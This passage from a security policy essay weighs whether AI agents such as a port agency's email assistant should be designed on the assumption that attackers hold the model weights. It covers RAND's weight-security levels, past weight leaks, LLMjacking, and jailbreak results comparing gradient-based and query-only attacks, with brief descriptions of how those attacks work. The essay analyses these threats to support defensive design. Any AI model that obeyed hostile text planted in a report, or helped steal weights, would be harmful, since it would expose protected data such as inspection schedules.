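Narrow access makes an assistant less useful, and the loss depends heavily on how the agency handles exceptions. Suppose analysts make 100 requests a day and each successful one saves ten minutes, or 1,000 minutes in total. With 12 files chosen in advance, the assistant can handle 85 requests immediately. For each of the other 15, an analyst spends four minutes selecting more files. Analysts also spend one minute reviewing each of 50 drafts. The agency still saves 890 minutes, 11 percent less than the original 1,000.

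If an administrator had to approve every extra file by the next day, the analysts might do those 15 tasks by hand, and the loss would rise to 20 percent. They would also have a reason to ask for permanent broad access. In the purchasing agent scenario, the organization grants broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once.

Restricting files to prevent leaks can also make the assistant's answers worse, because checking them may require more files. If the assistant can read only 12 files and a thirteenth contradicts the hostile report, it can't mention the contradiction. The agency can reduce this problem by restricting files according to sensitivity instead of number, so the assistant can consult thousands of published reports but none of the inspection schedules.

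The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering simpler solutions instead of an agent for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Where an agent is worthwhile, they advise introducing it in phases and giving it more access and independence as people learn its limits. They also advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

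Phased deployment works better against accidents than against a patient attacker. Six months without an incident may show that the assistant handles ordinary reports well, but an attacker practicing on his own copy of the model would cause no incidents at the agency. He could wait until the agency had extended the assistant's access from 12 files to 5,000, then send the report he had prepared. Before each extension, the agency should repeat the damage calculation with the chance of manipulation still set to 1.

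## Whether designers should assume the model is known

Setting the chance of manipulation to 1 means designing the port assistant for an attacker who may never turn up. The agency loses some useful work as a result, so it needs a good reason. The known-model assumption, that the adversary already has the weights, supplies one if four premises hold:

1. Secrecy may fail against a capable state.
2. The victim may not learn that it has failed.
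3. Having the weights makes attacks materially more likely to succeed or harder to detect.
4. Designing for the worst case costs less than the harm it averts.

The second premise matters because an agency that would always find out about a theft could keep its more convenient design until then. If the developer has published the weights, only the last two premises are necessary.

### RAND's security levels

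*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, is the most complete public study of weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

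| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, least privilege |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
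| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may not have prepared for them.

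The higher levels involve measures such as SL4's hardware limits on output. If a device capped the output of the port agency's server at 200 kilobytes a second, roughly enough to send answers to 1,000 people at once, copying the weights would take more than eight days instead of 19 minutes. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use.

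The experts disagreed even more about what it takes to stop a state. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. The first premise therefore rests more on expert judgment than on measurement. But the premise is just that secrecy *may* fail, which only the most optimistic of these experts would deny.

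Companies have improved their security since 2024, though probably not to SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post in the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts them at about SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, but Anthropic once described its own security in similar terms. Its earlier security standard promised strong protection against most attackers but excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", according to the newsletter ailabwatch. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026.

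If customers hold copies of a model, its weights can be stolen from them as well as from the developer. Suppose twenty agencies run the same model on their own servers, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of having the weights stolen in any year. Over five years, the chance of a theft from any one agency is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent. The chance of a theft from at least one of the twenty is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An agency could therefore protect its own copy and still be running a model whose weights were stolen from another agency.

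### What outsiders have obtained so far

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, of someone irreversibly leaking one of the most capable models of its time. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared on the internet soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model. Both leaks came through people the developer had given the weights to, and neither required a foreign intelligence service. A vendor with twenty government customers could lose control of its weights in the same way.

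In more recent cases, people have gained access to a model but not its weights. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group had been using it without authorization since its release. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

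The group could query Mythos as a paying customer could, but it couldn't calculate gradients or keep the model after Anthropic closed the account. The same limits apply to criminals who hijack other people's paid access, a practice called LLMjacking. In November 2026, John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, named LLMjacking as one of the main findings of a new report, according to *Google*, a Greek news article from enikos.gr. The practice is useful for rehearsing attacks because it gives an attacker many free queries that look like someone else's. The access ends when the victim changes the stolen password or key.

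Distillation campaigns, such as those described in the September 2026 advisory, produce imitations with different weights. They are evidence that foreign companies want the capabilities of American models, but they don't show that anyone has stolen the weights. If anything, a company that had the weights would have less need to send millions of queries.

Other intruders have reached AI companies' internal messaging systems. A hacker reportedly compromised OpenAI's in 2023, as attacksurfaceai notes. In October 2026, red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #192*. A thief could learn from engineers' messages where the weights are and who can open them, although nobody has reported that these intruders took any weights.

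There is also evidence that people have tried to infiltrate AI companies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that states and insiders might obtain information about its models. The warning alone is weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, but Anthropic also wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this statement and relays a Financial Times report on how the companies have responded. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put up "tented spaces" in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees.

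None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a government stealing a leading closed model's weights. The case for the first premise is that states have the means and a motive to steal them, that companies' defenses probably fall short of what RAND thinks is necessary, and that weights have leaked in much simpler ways.

### Whether the victim would find out

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't notice anything missing. RAND says most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts added that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

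The experts' statement doesn't quite establish the premise, because a victim can discover a theft and keep quiet about it. The difference hardly matters to the port agency, which hears nothing from the vendor whether the vendor missed the theft or discovered it and didn't tell its customers.

Some developers may also have looked for the wrong signs of theft. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advised the State Department on AI risks, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at an AI lab saw no cause for concern about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. The newspaper got the story third-hand, so it may not be accurate. Even so, the reasoning would be wrong, because a state that wanted the weights to find the model's weaknesses would have no reason to release a product based on them.

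Treating silence as evidence of theft would be equally wrong, because then no number of years without a reported theft could count against the claim that models have been stolen. The second premise requires only that silence be weak evidence of safety, and RAND's experts give good grounds for that.

### How much the weights help an attacker

Comparisons of closed and open-weight models can mislead designers about how much an attacker gains from having the weights. *SoK* (2025) tried the same 16 query-only jailbreaks on both kinds of model, without added defenses. The attacks succeeded 26.5 percent of the time on closed models and 36.8 percent on open-weight ones. But the attacker only sent queries in both cases, so the difference doesn't measure that gain.

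Much of the gap came from open-weight models answering harmful requests that they would have answered without an attack. The attacks added harmful answers at almost the same rate for both groups, 20.4 percent for closed models and 21.2 percent for open-weight ones. Some attacks reduced harmful answers. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of the plain requests but only 24.8 percent after the attacks had reworded them.

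A fairer test keeps the model the same and varies the attacker's access. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) compares many attacks on the same open models. On Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, GCG, which uses the weights to calculate gradients, succeeded about 33 percent of the time. PAIR, which needs only queries, uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request after seeing the answers. It succeeded about 9 percent of the time. On Vicuna, a model with much weaker refusals, GCG succeeded about 66 percent of the time and PAIR about 54 percent. Access to the weights therefore helped much more against Llama 2 than against Vicuna.

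But a better method can make up for the missing weights. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported 100 percent success on the same Llama 2 model with 50 harmful requests. Their program makes random changes to the wording and keeps those that raise the probability of a compliant first word. It needs next-token probabilities but not gradients, so *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes it as a gray-box attack. A vendor can stop returning those probabilities to customers, but anyone with a copy of the model can still compute them.

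The results of *One Leak Away* fit the same pattern. GCG did better with the fine-tuned models' own weights than with only the weights of the published originals. But the researchers' improved method, which didn't use the fine-tuned weights, did better than GCG did with them.

These studies tested jailbreaks on small, older chat models, so their percentages are weak evidence of how a modern agent would respond to a hostile report. Together, the studies suggest that having the weights makes a given method more effective, but that an ingenious attacker without the weights can often do as well as a conventional attacker who has them.

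The other half of the third premise, that attacks become harder to detect, is better supported, because the deployed system has no record of an attacker's practice on a private copy.

### If queries are already enough

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think the assumption pointless. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes white-box methods as often infeasible against proprietary models and query-only attacks as the more realistic threat. In both CAISI's tests and the Gray Swan contest, people hijacked agents, apparently without access to the model weights. If an attacker with an ordinary account can do this, planning for one who has stolen the weights may only add expense.

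For many commercial chatbots, the skeptic is probably right. The port assistant is different because the report's author can't query it, and the vendor can watch or close any account he uses for practice. A private copy of the model becomes more useful to him as vendors get better at monitoring and closing those accounts.

The skeptic's evidence also supports the design that follows from assuming the model is known. If the model will probably obey hostile text written by an attacker who doesn't have the weights, the agency has even more reason to limit what the assistant can do. Beyond that, the assumption mostly changes how the agency tests the system and interprets the results. The agency would give its testers the weights, and it wouldn't take a year of logs without attacks as a sign that nobody was preparing one.

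### What secrecy is still worth

Another objection is that secrecy doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. SL3 security would keep out the criminals who make up most of an ordinary agency's attackers. Even the most capable states carry out only a handful of top-priority operations, and they are unlikely to use one against a port's email assistant. Each barrier also gives the defender another chance to catch an intruder. If designers assume that the weights have already leaked, managers may decide that protecting them isn't worth the money, which would make a leak more likely.

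Most of this is true, and it is compatible with assuming that the model is known. As with secret ciphers, a designer can plan for exposure while the security team tries to prevent it. Securing the model would still be worthwhile even if every application were safe, because a thief could otherwise use the model's capabilities.

The cost to the attacker is also lower than it looks. RAND notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure pays much less for each new operation than the full cost of developing that capability. A state might steal a leading model for its skill at programming or cyberattacks, without any thought of ports. Once it has the files, using them to prepare a hostile report takes little more than computing time. The state needs only one good reason to steal the model, and it can then use the copy against every organization that runs it.

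### The price of preparing for the worst

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the system. Let t be the chance that a capable attacker makes a serious attempt during the system's life, and q the chance that he has the weights. Let a be his chance of success with the weights and b his chance without them. An ordinary design with broad access loses H if he succeeds. A restricted design lets him succeed every time but loses only h. The expected saving from the restricted design is

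t × {[qa + (1 − q)b] × H − h}

Suppose t is 10 percent, a is 80 percent, b is 20 percent, H is $50 million and h is $1 million. These figures are invented, and a real agency could only guess at the real values.

- If the attacker certainly lacks the weights, the restricted design saves $0.9 million.
- If there is a 30 percent chance that he has them, it saves $1.8 million.
- If he certainly has them, it saves $3.9 million.

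The agency should choose the restricted design if its cost, including the analysts' lost time, is less than the saving. A $2 million design would be worthwhile only if the agency thought the attacker was fairly likely to have the weights. The agency should adopt a $500,000 design even if it trusts the vault completely.

The result also depends heavily on the skeptic's point about queries. If b is 60 percent instead of 20, the restricted design saves $2.9 million even when the weights are safe, so learning that the attacker has them raises the saving by only $1 million. If the possible losses were a hundred times smaller, as they might be for a chatbot that answers questions about port opening hours, the saving would be at most $39,000, which wouldn't pay for much redesign.

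The calculation leaves out what else the agency could buy with the money. RAND generally recommends that an organization finish the measures at one security level before starting on the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. An agency that hasn't updated its software would probably gain more from doing so than from hiring testers to attack its assistant using a copy of the weights.

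Restrictions can also reduce security if analysts find the approved tool useless. Analysts whose assistant can't open most of the files they need may paste those files into a public chatbot at home, where the agency has no control over them. An agency that refuses to deploy an assistant runs the same risk, and also loses whatever analysts might have noticed with the assistant's help.

The cheapest preparations also prevent common failures, which partly answers the objection. RAND puts least privilege at SL1, along with multifactor login, so even a poorly funded organization should have it. An assistant that can open only 12 files does less damage if it makes a mistake, an analyst loses her password, or an attacker has the weights. But the objection still applies to expensive measures, such as rebuilding the assistant around a fixed plan, testing it with the weights, or keeping a second model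 ready. An agency has to justify those by the harm they would prevent.

### Assuming it everywhere or only in some places

A government could require every agency to assume that attackers know the model in every system. The rule would be simple, and nobody would have to guess who might attack or whether a vendor had kept its weights safe. But the operator of the opening-hours chatbot would have to do the same analysis as an intelligence service. Officials who must analyze dozens of harmless systems may give the dangerous one no more attention than the rest.

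Alternatively, the government could apply the assumption only to systems that face a state adversary and where an attack would have serious consequences. This would direct the money to the systems that need it most, and it fits RAND's view that capable states are the hardest attackers to keep out. But other attackers can get the weights too. After LLaMA leaked, anyone could download it. A smuggler who wants the inspection schedule isn't a state adversary, so the narrower policy would exempt the port assistant from the assumption even if it ran on a model he could get for free.

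An agency may also misjudge the consequences. A chatbot that is harmless at launch might later get access to the staff calendar, or another assistant might start acting on its output. An exemption granted at launch would then still apply, even though it was no longer justified.

A better policy would require every agency to follow one easy rule, which is never to give a system access on the ground that attackers don't have its model. It would require more demanding precautions only for systems whose failure could do serious harm, whether the likely attacker is a government or a smuggler. Someone would still have to decide what counts as serious, but agencies already make that judgment about their other computer systems, and they can make it without knowing what a foreign intelligence service has stolen.

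An agency can check how far a system depends on secrecy by asking what it would change if the weights appeared online tomorrow. The agency might change nothing about an opening-hours chatbot. But if the port agency would immediately withdraw its assistant's access to the inspection schedule, the schedule's safety already depends on a secret that the agency shares with the vendor and nineteen other customers.
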